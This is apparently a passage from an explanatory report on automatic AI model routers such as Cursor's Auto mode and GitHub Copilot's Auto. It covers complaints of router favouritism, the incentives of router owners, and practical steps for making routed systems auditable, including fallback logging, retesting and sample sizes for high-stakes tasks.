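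Some Cursor users suspect its Auto mode of favouritism. In the forum thread *Auto router broken, ONLY ever picks Grok 4.5*, one complained that Auto always chose the model of the company that was buying Cursor, and another said that everyone at their company got the same result in every mode. Cursor's staff replied that the choice reflected task fit and available capacity. In another thread, *Model selection switching to grok 4.5*, staff acknowledged a bug that steered new chats to Grok and re-enabled Grok for people who had turned it off.

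These complaints are weak evidence of bias. Cursor designed the router to use Grok whenever it predicts that the user will be satisfied, so even an unbiased router would produce a large share of Grok answers. The complaints do show why disclosure matters, because outsiders can't tell a biased router from an unbiased one. Staff wrote in *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?* that Cursor keeps no separate public list of Auto's current models and doesn't share the routing algorithm.

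Other router owners have different incentives. GitHub charges paying users according to the chosen model's price, so choosing a cheaper model lowers its revenue as well as its costs. On the free plan, it keeps whatever a cheaper model saves. Auto also lets GitHub steer requests away from overloaded models, and GitHub lists fewer rate limits among Auto's advantages for users. A gateway that took a percentage of spending would earn more from expensive models, while a company selling a flat subscription earns more by using cheap ones.

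The companies' case for automatic choice doesn't depend on any of this. Most people won't study dozens of models, and Cursor argues that developers who stick to one favourite pay frontier prices for routine work. A router can also react to an outage or a new release faster than a person can. Cursor said at the router's launch that "Model neutrality has always been core" to its product, which is harder to believe now that it belongs to a company that sells its own model.

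### Making a routed system auditable

If a routed system gives a harmful answer, somebody has to be able to find out which model produced it and why. The first requirement is a log that records, for each call, the task type, the router's settings, the model that answered, any model that refused first, and the cost.

Bricken and colleagues warn that logs of the requested model are wrong whenever a fallback happens. They recommend using the usage record, which lists every attempt, because once a conversation has fallen back, later turns can go straight to the fallback model without a new marker in the response. When an agent has several helpers, only the one that triggered the safeguard changes models, so a single session can contain work by two models.

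Gateways can collect much of this automatically. Cloudflare's *Identify AI model overuse with User Insights* (2026) describes free reports that break usage down by task, model, turn and user. Cloudflare promotes them for finding expensive models doing simple work, but they could also show a cheap model answering questions about doses.

The second requirement is a list of tasks that never go through the router. The pharmacy's software can usually identify dose requests, so the developer can send them to one exact version of a tested model. Microsoft suggests its router's "quality" mode for critical outputs, but the router still chooses the model. In the Copilot team's tests, that mode fixed fewer bugs than the best single model.

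Naming a model doesn't guarantee that it will answer. If a hospital uses Fable 5.2 through the API for questions about poisoning, Anthropic's toxicology safeguard may block some of them. Unless the developer has set up a fallback, the hospital's software receives a refusal with the same status code as a successful answer, so a program that checks only for errors would miss it.

Finally, the developer has to test the system again whenever the pool of models changes, which happens often and sometimes at short notice. GitHub added Grok Code Fast 1 to the Auto setting in Copilot's free plan on March 4, 2026 (*Grok Code Fast 1 is now available in Copilot Free auto model*, 2026). It withdrew the model from Copilot on May 15, earlier than planned, because the provider was retiring it. OpenAI planned to withdraw its models from Cursor on November 12 after the SpaceX purchase, then extended the deadline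 and agreed in December to keep them there.

A version number doesn't necessarily reveal such changes. The version of Azure's router dated November 18, 2025 now includes GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both much newer than that date. A developer who fixed the router's version could still get answers from models that nobody had tested on the application.

The new tests should score high-stakes tasks separately, because a rise in dose errors would barely change the overall average. They also need many questions on those tasks. A model that answers 300 dose questions without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 1%, twice that of the strong model in the pharmacy example. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence takes about 600 questions answered without a mistake.
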